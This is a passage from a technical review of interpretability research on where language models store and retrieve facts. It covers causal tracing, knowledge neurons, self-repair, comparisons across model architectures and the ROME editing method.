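Each of these can be true while another is false. Zhang and Nanda (*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, 2023) point out that the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task. It is probably necessary for naming the Space Needle's city, but that is no reason to think it stores the city. Conversely, if two layers store the same link, the model can lose either one and still answer. Hochman and colleagues found second paths for most of the facts they tested, so this may be common. Control doesn't imply storage either. Wang and Veitch (*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, 2025) give an example in which editing random locations worked as well as training the full model.

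A layer that transmits a fact is especially easy to mistake for one that stores it. In *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning*, Bahador (2025) gave a version of GPT-2 a question about a medical abbreviation, followed by either the right answer or a wrong one. Patching the final output layer from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one completely restored the model's preference for the right answer, and Bahador concluded that knowledge of definitions is localized there. But patching the last step of the computation would restore the preference for any fact, wherever the model stored it.

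### Causal tracing step by step

The best-known evidence about location comes from causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, still calls this family of methods the "gold standard for localization". A trace takes three runs of the model:

1. In the *clean run*, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenter saves the vector at every position and layer. The probability of "Seattle" is $P$.
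2. In the *corrupted run*, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to $P_*$.
3. In the *restored run*, the embeddings are just as noisy, but the experimenter puts back one clean vector, at position $i$ and layer $\ell$. Later layers then work with a mixture of clean and corrupted vectors. The probability of "Seattle" is now $P_{*,\,\text{clean}(i,\ell)}$.

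Two differences summarize the result:

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect}(i,\ell) = P_{*,\,\text{clean}(i,\ell)} - P_*$$

The total effect measures how much damage the noise did, and the indirect effect measures how much of it one clean vector repairs.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the answer from 27% to about 8%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last subject token helped most at layer 15, where it recovered an average of 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. The team called this region the early site. They also found a late site at the last position in the upper layers, which they considered unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

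The next experiment restored the outputs of MLPs or attention instead of whole vectors. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the late site.

A further experiment gives better evidence about the MLPs. The team restored a clean vector at the subject as before, but held the later MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values. Clean vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. A clean early vector therefore helps only if the MLPs above it can process it, and by the higher layers most of that processing is complete. Holding attention outputs to their corrupted values did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers.

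These results don't show that a fact is stored in layer 15. The vector there includes everything that earlier layers have added, so the peak shows where that sum is most useful to the rest of the network. It doesn't show that layer 15 contributed more than its neighbors. Meng and colleagues proposed that many middle MLPs build up the information together, and that any of them could store a given fact equally well.

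### What windows and averages hide

Restoring the output of a single MLP had almost no effect. The 6.6-point figure comes from restoring ten consecutive layers at once, and the effect peaked with the window centered on layer 17, which covers layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the network. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also restores windows of layers for the same reason.

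Restoring a window of layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each layer alone. Zhang and Nanda restored the MLPs in GPT-2 XL one at a time, added up the effects of neighboring layers, and compared the total with the effect of restoring the same layers together. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. The layers in a window may perform one computation together, or the window may keep corrupted information out for longer. Either way, a sharp peak in a plot made with windows can come from a much weaker peak in the individual layers.

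For each sentence, Meng and colleagues also looked for the window of MLP outputs that most raised the probability of the answer. On average, these windows brought it to 23.6%, close to the original 27%. The best single choice of window and position for all sentences reached only 15.0%. Choosing the best window separately for each sentence favors lucky results, but a gap this large suggests that the decisive layers or tokens differ between facts, which averaging over facts hides.

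Individual traces support this. When GPT-2 XL named the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". When it located the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Electric" wasn't decisive either. In both cases, an earlier word in the name already identifies the company.

### Noise, swapped subjects and the choice of metric

Causal tracing needs a baseline in which the model doesn't know the subject. To create one, Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, and they found similar patterns with several other kinds of noise. But when the noise had the same standard deviation as the embeddings, the total effect was too small for them to tell which vectors mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noise only slightly weaker than the original can still let the model answer correctly.

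The alternative to adding noise is to replace the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, restoring MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL produced a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped subjects, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out.

They suspect that noise not only removes information but also disrupts the model's normal processing, because the model never encountered such embeddings in training. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads normally place 58% of their attention on "Mary" and copy that name. These heads still attended strongly to one name after a swap of names, but after noise they divided their attention between "Mary"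 (26%) and "John" (21%). Restoring the heads that guide them repaired the answer fully after a swap, but only about half after noise.

The noise results could still be correct. A swap traces only what distinguishes the two landmarks, whereas noise also hides what they share, such as being in Europe, which may explain some of the difference in peak height. Zhang and Nanda don't consider the noise results illusory, and for some arithmetic tasks they found sharper peaks with swaps. But they recommend swapping wherever a suitable subject exists.

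The choice of metric matters too. Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the answer, which responds unevenly to the same amount of support. Raising a token's logit by 2 lifts its probability from 1% to 7%, or from 50% to 88%. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference between the right answer $r$ and a wrong one $r'$:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(r) - \text{logit}(r')$$

Subtracting one answer's logit from another's also removes the influence of components that favor both answers equally, such as one that promotes city names in general. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026), for example, measures the logit of "Virginia" minus that of "Milan" for a prompt about Virginia State Route 33.

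For facts, the metric affects which *token* seems important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token and divided them by the effects at the middle tokens of the name:

| Baseline | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token clearly has the largest effect when the metric is probability, but the middle tokens matter more when the metric is logit difference and the input is corrupted with noise. The model evidently does some useful processing before it reaches the end of the name.

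### One fact, several layers

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, rewording the question shouldn't change the location. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), which demonstrates a tool for exploring knowledge in models, tested different wordings in GPT-2 XL. The table gives the layer identified for each wording.

| Prompt | Expected answer | Layer |
|---|---|---|
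| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |

These are illustrations rather than a survey, and Benz and colleagues say the variation needs proper study. They found similar patterns for other facts, though the results tended to fall in the same general region of the network.

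The prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" and "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" begin with the same words. Because of the causal mask, the clean vectors at "Tower" are identical in both prompts at every layer, so the model cannot have looked up the city at different depths there. Yet tracing points to layer 16 for one prompt and layer 20 for the other. Apart from chance differences in the noise, the shift must come from how the model uses those vectors when it processes the rest of the prompt. A trace therefore measures an interaction between the subject and the rest of the prompt, even when the experimenter restores only vectors at the subject.

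### Knowledge neurons

A stronger claim about location is that a handful of neurons express each fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made it about BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks and can read the words on both sides. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored each MLP neuron by gradually raising its activation from zero to its normal value $\bar w$ and adding up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded:

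$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the right answer. It kept neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron, then discarded any that did not recur across enough phrasings of the same fact, which left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect.

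The neurons clearly influence the answer, but their small number results from the method. Dai and colleagues adjusted the recurrence threshold until the average number of neurons for each relation fell between two and five. A 29% loss also leaves most of the original probability in place, so the neurons are far from strictly necessary.

Most of these neurons were in BERT's top layers, whereas Meng and colleagues emphasized the middle layers of GPT-2. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Dai and colleagues measured neurons at the blank, where the model predicts the answer, while the early site in GPT-2 is at the subject. The type of model may also matter, since *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) found such neurons mainly in the final layers of a multilingual BERT, but in early, middle and final layers of a multilingual GPT.

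Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found just two neurons for the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those", one for singular and one for plural. The search found the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those". By Dai and colleagues' measures, grammatical number was about as localized as facts, and its neurons were in the same layers.

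Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which is grammatical with singular nouns but occurs more often with plural ones. Suppressing the neurons also overturned at most 5.2% of the model's grammatical choices. Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which editing facts through knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

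Part of this conclusion depends on what counts as knowledge. Niu and colleagues expect a model that knows Ottawa is the capital of Canada to give the same fact in reverse and to treat synonyms alike. A model could fail both tests and still store a one-way link from "Canada" to "Ottawa" in particular weights. The grammar result is more damaging because the search also finds a few influential neurons for things that aren't facts. Finding such neurons is therefore weak evidence that a model has a special store for facts.

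The neurons also change with the wording of the question. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) searched for neurons separately for each phrasing of a fact, then calculated what share of these neurons appeared for more than one phrasing. They classed a fact as inconsistent if this share fell below a threshold. In Llama 3 8B, 70% or 77% of facts were inconsistent, depending on the threshold, counting only facts on which three search methods agreed. Even for consistent facts, fewer than a fifth of the neurons recurred on average. For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons found with one phrasing seldom affected the answers to others. Chen and colleagues propose that knowledge neurons belong to a query rather than to a fact.

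### Self-repair

Knocking out a component to test whether it is necessary can mislead, because backup heads and other parts of the network can make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair during factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly adds to the logit of the top token, called its direct effect, and compared this with how much that logit dropped when they replaced the output with the same layer's output from another prompt.

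For most prompts and layers, removing a layer reduced support for the answer by less than the layer's direct effect. The reduction should have been at least that large, since later layers also lose the removed layer's output. When the team replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 supported the answer more strongly. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less. For knockouts in the middle layers, these changes together produced the recovery of about 70% that Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

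Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to individual attention heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit after the knockout, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is gone. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, and the knockout makes the head look less than half as important as it was.

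Self-repair has been found in models of several families and sizes, but its strength varied greatly from one token to the next. Knocking out a head sometimes raised the logit. Possibly 30% of self-repair happens without another component taking over, because a model divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length before the output. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so the division leaves every remaining contribution slightly larger.

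Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They asked four models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal for the verdict. The team varied this signal by degrees and measured how much other components supported the right verdict:

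$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\, \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal. It is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the experimenter removes the difference between true and false, and −1 when the neurons take the values they have for the opposite statement. Each component $r$ has a fixed $\gamma_r$. Suppose that $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −2. The component contributes −1.5 in a normal run, 0.5 when the signal is gone, and 2.5 when it is reversed. The component follows the same rule in all three cases and works against the main neurons in a normal run, although the increase looks like a backup switching on.

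Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights like the one in this example. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two others fairly well. This is good evidence that many apparent backups were active all along, but weaker evidence that all self-repair works this way, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the components for their connection to words about truth and falsity and didn't test open-ended recall.

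Knocking out a neuron by setting it to zero, to its average value or to its value from another prompt changes $\lambda$ by different amounts, and these amounts vary between prompts. Two studies can therefore knock out the same neuron and reach different conclusions about whether it is necessary.

One remedy is to stop a suspected backup from responding. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures the repair that a head $u$ provides after the loss of a set of heads $S$ as

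$$\text{repair}(u \mid S) = m(\text{ablate } S) - m(\text{ablate } S,\ \text{freeze } u)$$

where $m$ is the model's performance. If performance falls further when the experimenter holds $u$ fixed, $u$ was compensating. The method has so far been applied to tasks such as copying names and repeated tokens, so how well it would find backups for facts is unknown.

### Stating a localization claim

Since the result depends on so many choices, a useful claim about location has to name at least the component, the position, the set of prompts, the baseline and the intervention, including how the researchers measured its effect. The main MLP result from causal tracing would then read as follows.

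| Element | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|
| Component | MLP outputs in ten consecutive layers, centered on layer 17 |
| Position | Last subject token |
| Prompts | 1,000 factual statements that the model completed correctly |
| Baseline | The same prompts with strong noise on the subject's embeddings |
| Intervention | Restoring the clean outputs, which raised the probability of the answer by 6.6 points on average |

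In this form, the claim is about transmission, meaning that these outputs carry information that helps the model recover the answer. Showing that they are necessary would require knocking them out and checking for self-repair. A claim about storage would require evidence about the weights themselves, and if it concerns a single fact, it should also hold across several phrasings of that fact.

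## Differences between model families

Most of the evidence for the standard account comes from GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the Pythia models, all left-to-right transformers of similar design. Newer families differ from them in training data, vocabulary and many architectural details. A few don't use attention or don't process text from left to right. Comparisons between families can show which parts of the account apply to language models in general.

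### Seventeen models and three tests

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* studies 17 models with 0.12 to 14 billion parameters: five GPT models (including GPT-J), three Llama models, five Qwen2.5 models and four DeepSeek models. For each model, it uses 100 CounterFact statements that the model completed correctly and measures effects at the last token of the subject.

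The DeepSeek models are distilled models, made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the output of DeepSeek's much larger R1, so they are not really a fourth family. Counted by origin, the sample contains eight Qwen, five GPT and four Llama models. In causal tracing, the distilled models generally behaved like the models they came from, which suggests that further training leaves the recall mechanism largely in place.

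The team first applied restoration, the standard form of causal tracing, to attention and MLP outputs. In most GPT and Llama models, early MLPs had the largest effects. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, early attention stood out instead, while the team describes attention and MLPs as contributing together in the other Qwen sizes. Early attention also contributed clearly in GPT-2 Large.

Next they used severing, a test from Meng and colleagues that restores a clean vector while holding the attention or MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The table shows the share of the restored vector's effect that severing removed, for the layers where each component's effects were most concentrated.

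| Model | Loss from severing attention | Loss from severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

On this test, Qwen looks almost the same as Llama, and GPT-2 XL depends on attention the most. That contradicts the restoration results. To explain this, the team argues that severing an attention layer understates the role of attention because information can take other routes. But GPT-2 XL has such routes too, and severing its attention still caused a 31% drop.

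The team gave more weight to a knockout test, in which they set the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. They measured the effect using Geva and colleagues' attributes rate metric, but also counted near-synonyms of the words associated with the subject, as judged by a separate language model. At the threshold they chose, "computer" matches "laptop", but "movie" narrowly fails to match "cinema".

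Knocking out early MLPs did the most damage in most GPT models, while knocking out early attention caused a marked drop in most Qwen models. The 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models depended on early MLPs. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model depended on early attention, although restoration had shown no clear attention effect in it. Among the distilled Qwen models, the largest depended on both components, and the 7-billion-parameter model gave inconsistent results.

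### Does Qwen keep facts in attention?

The team concludes that Qwen models store a substantial share of their facts in early attention. The knockout can't establish this, because early attention also combines the pieces of a name. Without it, the vector at "Tower" can't access "Eiffel", and the model can't look up the right attributes, no matter where it stores them. Zeroing early attention would therefore reduce the number of associated words even in a model that kept every fact in its MLPs.

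Other work makes this division of labor plausible. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) proposes that attention heads convey the identity of a sequence to MLPs, which store the memories. The timing also fits, since the effects of attention in the Qwen models were concentrated in the fourth layer. Most models with rotary position encoding, which Qwen uses, take one to five layers to combine words split into two tokens, and more layers for longer names.

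Restoration has a related weakness. For a single head, the attention output at the last subject token $i$ has three parts:

$$a_i = \underbrace{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{rest of name}} A_{ic}\,x_c W_{VO}}_{\text{earlier pieces of the name}} + \underbrace{A_{ii}\,x_i W_{VO}}_{\text{the token itself}} + \underbrace{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{before name}} A_{ic}\,x_c W_{VO}}_{\text{words before the name}}$$

The first two parts of a clean output carry information about which name the prompt contains. Putting that output into the corrupted run can let the later layers look up the entity with that name, even if no attention head stores a fact.

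The team tested 100 sentences with single-token subjects. These names have no earlier pieces, so the first part of the sum disappears. Qwen2.5 1.5B and its distilled relative still showed stronger early attention effects than the GPT models, and the team concludes that the reliance on attention is an intrinsic property of Qwen. The result makes it less likely that joining word pieces explains the whole difference. But the team reports only restoration for these names, and the second part of the sum can still carry the token's identity. In all the models tested this way, the effect at the word after the subject also grew, so some of the processing may happen there when a name is short.

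Knocking out early attention on single-token names would be a more decisive test. If the attributes still disappeared, the cause could not be a failure to join the name's tokens. If they survived, that failure would probably explain the original result. Replacing the attention outputs with their averages would be better than zeroing them, since zeroing can disrupt a model in other ways.

For names that span several tokens, researchers could let attention combine the tokens in the early layers, then replace its outputs with averages in later layers. Google DeepMind's team did this in Pythia from layer 2 onwards, with little harm to recall of athletes' sports. If the same intervention destroyed recall in Qwen, later attention would have to be doing more than combining the name's tokens. Showing that attention heads store the attributes would still require evidence from their weights, such as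 a mapping from names to attributes.

Some evidence suggests that MLPs contribute to recall in Qwen. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports a trace of Qwen2.5-7B in which MLPs carried most of the early effect and attention made a secondary contribution. The entity cells in that model, which can bring back facts about an entity whose name is missing, are also MLP neurons. At most, the evidence supports the claim that recall depends more on early attention in Qwen than in most GPT models.

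The reason for the difference is unknown. The South Korean team compared MLP width, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, but none of these separated Qwen from the other families. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B have MLPs of similar width (8,192 and 8,960 neurons) and the same type of attention, yet the team classed the Llama model as relying on MLPs and the Qwen model as relying on attention.

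### The depth of recall

Families also differ in how far up the network recall happens. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, traced 100 CounterFact prompts in each of six models to decide which layers to edit. They restored the whole vector at the last subject token, one layer at a time, and measured

$$\text{effect} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

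An effect of 0 means no recovery, and 1 means full recovery. For each model, the six consecutive layers with the largest total effect were selected.

| Model | Layers in model | Selected layers | Peak layer | Effect at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 32 | 8–13 | 11 | 0.34 |
| OLMo 2 7B, instruct | 32 | 9–14 | 12 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 32 | 2–7 | 4 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 32 | 3–8 | 4 | 0.34 |
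| Qwen3 8B, base | 36 | 6–11 | 8 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 8B, instruct | 36 | 12–17 | 14 | 1.12 |

Every peak is in the first half of the network, as the standard account predicts. Llama's comes earliest, which agrees with Hochman and colleagues' finding that paths were shorter in Llama 3.1 8B than in Qwen3 8B. But the base and instruct versions of Qwen3 peak six layers apart, nearly as far apart as Llama and OLMo 2. A layer range found in one version of a model may therefore be wrong for another.

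These figures are rough. Kwon and colleagues kept only prompts where noise lowered the answer's probability by more than one percentage point, which left between 41 and 62 per model. That threshold is low for a ratio, because when noise lowers the probability by only two points, a small rise after restoration looks like a large recovery. Such cases may explain the average of 1.12 for Qwen3, which means that restoring a single vector appeared to more than undo the damage. Because they restored whole vectors, their traces can't separate the effects of attention from those of MLPs.

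### Models that divide their MLPs into experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per token. Mixtral 8x7B has eight in each of its 32 layers and uses two. If MLPs supply facts, a fact might be traceable to a particular expert.

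*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* tests this on 256 CounterFact prompts per model. The researchers used half of the prompts to choose a layer and an expert, and the other half to test that choice. They define an expert's contribution as the difference it makes to the output of its layer, with the router's decision held fixed:

$$c_e(x) = \text{MoE}(x) - \text{MoE}_{\setminus e}(x)$$

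where $\text{MoE}_{\setminus e}$ is the layer's output without expert $e$. After adding noise to the subject, they replaced the expert's corrupted contribution with its clean one. They then measured how far the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer recovered.

In Qwen3, restoring the whole output of layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90. Restoring expert 69 alone raised it by 0.46, about half as much. This was 0.40 more than the average for the other active experts in the layer. Using the expert's contribution from a prompt about a different fact didn't help, so the clean contribution carries something specific to the fact. However, restoring the expert never made the right answer the top prediction again.

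Mixtral showed no such expert. Restoring layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.46, but the selected expert accounted for only 0.10, less than the other active expert. Together, the two experts the router chose reproduced the layer's effect and outperformed randomly chosen pairs by 0.30.

Expert 69 is unlikely to store only a few particular facts, because an expert had to be active on at least half of the prompts used to choose it. The researchers intervened only at the late site, the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. Their results therefore don't show whether particular experts add attributes at the last subject token. The contrast between the models could equally come from the number of experts, their training data, or the different prompts that each model's selection rules allowed.

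### A model without attention

Mamba has neither attention nor separate MLPs. It moves information between tokens through a running state, which it updates as it reads from left to right. Each layer has one block, whose output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = W_o\,(s_i \otimes g_i)$$

Here $s_i$ carries information from earlier tokens, $g_i$ is a gate computed from the current position alone, and $\otimes$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* compares the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Mamba with a Pythia transformer of the same size.

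The researchers traced 400 facts by swapping subjects, such as replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé, instead of adding noise. As in GPT-2, clean vectors mattered at the last subject token in the early and middle layers, and at the last position in the late layers. Restoring the clean vector at the last position had almost no effect up to layer 46, but fully recovered the answer after that.

However, the parts of the block don't split into early and late roles as MLPs and attention do in the standard account. The signal from earlier tokens, $s_i$, mattered mainly at the late site, much like attention in a transformer. But no part had a strong effect only at the early site, and the output matrix $W_o$ was the most important part at both sites.

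Mamba also moves information in an order similar to that seen in transformers. In tests on 700 facts, the researchers blocked chosen tokens from passing information to any later token, in windows of ten layers. Blocking the words that express the relation lowered the answer's probability by up to 50%, with the greatest effect in the early and middle layers. Blocking the subject's tokens had the greatest effect in the earliest layers, where the model presumably combines the tokens of the name, and in layers 43 to 48, where it presumably passes on the attribute. This method is coarser than attention knockout because it cuts a token off from every later position, not just the last one.

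Linear maps from an entity to its attributes worked about equally well in Mamba and Pythia. They reproduced more than half of the model's answers for 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. In both models, they did badly on relations with many possible answers.

Since two very different architectures behave alike, the researchers suggest that the early site comes from the left-to-right order itself, which keeps both models from recognizing an entity before the end of its name.

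### Models that read in both directions

Masked diffusion models provide a test of that suggestion. They learn to fill in randomly masked tokens using the text on both sides. To generate text, they start from a row of masks and replace them over several steps. Every token in "Beats Music" can attend to the whole name, so "Music" has no structural advantage over "Beats".

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* pairs each diffusion model with a left-to-right model of similar size. It pairs LLaDA 8B, which was trained from scratch, with Llama 3 8B, and Dream 7B with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights were Dream's starting point. For the diffusion models, the researchers added eight masks after the prompt and read the answer's probability at the first mask.

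Both diffusion models had the same two sites as the models they were paired with. In the early site, MLPs at the last subject token again contributed most. Dream might have inherited this pattern from Qwen, but LLaDA was not derived from a left-to-right model. The early site can therefore form without left-to-right processing, although such processing may be one reason it appears in Mamba and GPT-2.

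The peaks were weaker in the diffusion models. Differences in confidence between the models could explain part of the gap, since high-confidence facts tend to give stronger traces. To account for this, the researchers grouped each model's facts by the probability the model gave the answer before noise was added. They then compared the two models in each pair within each probability range, though the facts in a range could differ between the two. The table gives the highest average share of the lost probability that restoration recovered.

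| Probability of the answer before noise | Llama 3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 78% | 14% | 77% | 35% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

The diffusion model had the lower peak in every probability range. The researchers conclude that the model spreads recall over more layers and positions. The lower peak could also occur because a restored vector helps less when its position can keep reading from corrupted positions on both sides.

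Knocking out MLPs and estimating their importance from gradients both supported this location, ranking the layers in nearly the same order as tracing did (rank correlations $\rho$ of 0.90 to 0.98). Tracing three more pairs of models showed a peak at the last subject token in five of the six. The exception was DiffuGPT, a 355-million-parameter diffusion model built from GPT-2 medium, which peaked at the first token of the name.

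Even when information passed through similar layers in models of the same type, those layers weren't always the best ones to edit. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best ones to edit ($\rho = 0.98$). In Dream, the match was poor ($\rho = 0.33$) because edits kept working in later layers, where the tracing effect had already faded.

### How far each step generalizes

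The table combines these comparisons with the results on word pieces, entity cells and extraction from other models.

| Step | Families tested | Strength of evidence | Known exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining word pieces | Eight transformer families, including GPT, Llama, Gemma, Pythia and BLOOM; Mamba indirectly | Strong for artificially split words, weaker for names | Models with learned absolute positions need several more layers |
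| Recognizing the entity | Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo, OpenLLaMA and Claude | Moderate for a signal that a name is familiar, weak for single neurons that identify an entity | Entity cells are clear only in Qwen2.5-7B |
| Adding attributes | GPT, Pythia, Llama, Qwen, OLMo, Mamba and diffusion models | Strong for an early site at the subject, moderate for MLPs as the source of attributes | Early attention matters more in Qwen and Llama 3.2 3B; Mamba has no component specific to the early site; DiffuGPT peaks at the first token of the name |
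| Extracting the attribute | GPT, Pythia, Llama, Qwen, Phi, Mamba and diffusion models | Strong for a late site at the last position, moderate for selection by attention heads | MLPs also contribute, including experts in Qwen3 and Mixtral; Mamba has no attention heads |

The positions and rough order of the steps are more consistent across model families than the components that carry them out. An early site at the subject and a late site at the answer appear in models with one-directional attention, bidirectional attention, and no attention. The claim that MLPs supply the facts and attention only moves them has less support, and it doesn't apply to Mamba, which has no attention.

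Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with about 1 to 30 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the strongest models of 2026. The few exceptions include Claude 3.5 Haiku and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models that researchers tested on two-step questions. The largest of the 17 models in the South Korean comparison has 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. Even within a family, results from small models don't extend smoothly to larger ones. In the knockout test, the 3-billion-parameter Llama differed from both the smaller and the larger model.

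## Editing stored facts

In 2022, researchers made GPT-2 XL treat Pierre Curie as a physician by changing one matrix in one MLP layer. The edited model then credited him with the first vaccine. It still wrongly described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. Such methods, known as knowledge editing or model editing, could correct outdated facts with little compute. They also offer evidence about where a model stores facts, although changing a fact by editing one layer doesn't prove that the fact was stored there.

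### Writing a fact into one MLP

Meng and colleagues published this method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), together with causal tracing. ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as an associative memory that returns a value when multiplied by the matching key. Suppose the goal is to make a model complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Sony". ROME takes three steps:

1. *Find the key $k$.* The model reads "Beats Music" after 50 short random openings. The key is the average activation of the chosen layer's MLP neurons at "Music", the last subject token.
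2. *Find the value $v$.* Gradient descent searches for an MLP output at "Music" that makes the model predict "Sony". A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions after "Beats Music is a" close to what they were, so that the name still refers to the same kind of thing. No weights change in this step.
3. *Change the matrix* so that it returns $v$ when it receives $k$.

The third step has an exact solution:

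$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

The difference $v - Wk$ is what must be added to the current output $Wk$ to produce $v$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia, summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text.

A case with two dimensions shows what the formula does. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, $k = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$. The current output is $Wk = (1, 0)$, so $\Lambda = (-1, 1)$ and

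$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix maps $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, as intended, but it also changes the output for an unrelated key, $(0.6, 0.8)$. The old matrix returned this key unchanged, and the new one returns $(0, 1.4)$, a shift of $(-0.6, 0.6)$. This shift is 60% of the edit because the key's component along $k$ is 0.6. Only a key perpendicular to $k$, such as $(0, 1)$, is unaffected.

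In a real model, $C$ reduces this interference. For any other key $x$, the shift is

$$(v - Wk)\,\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}x}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

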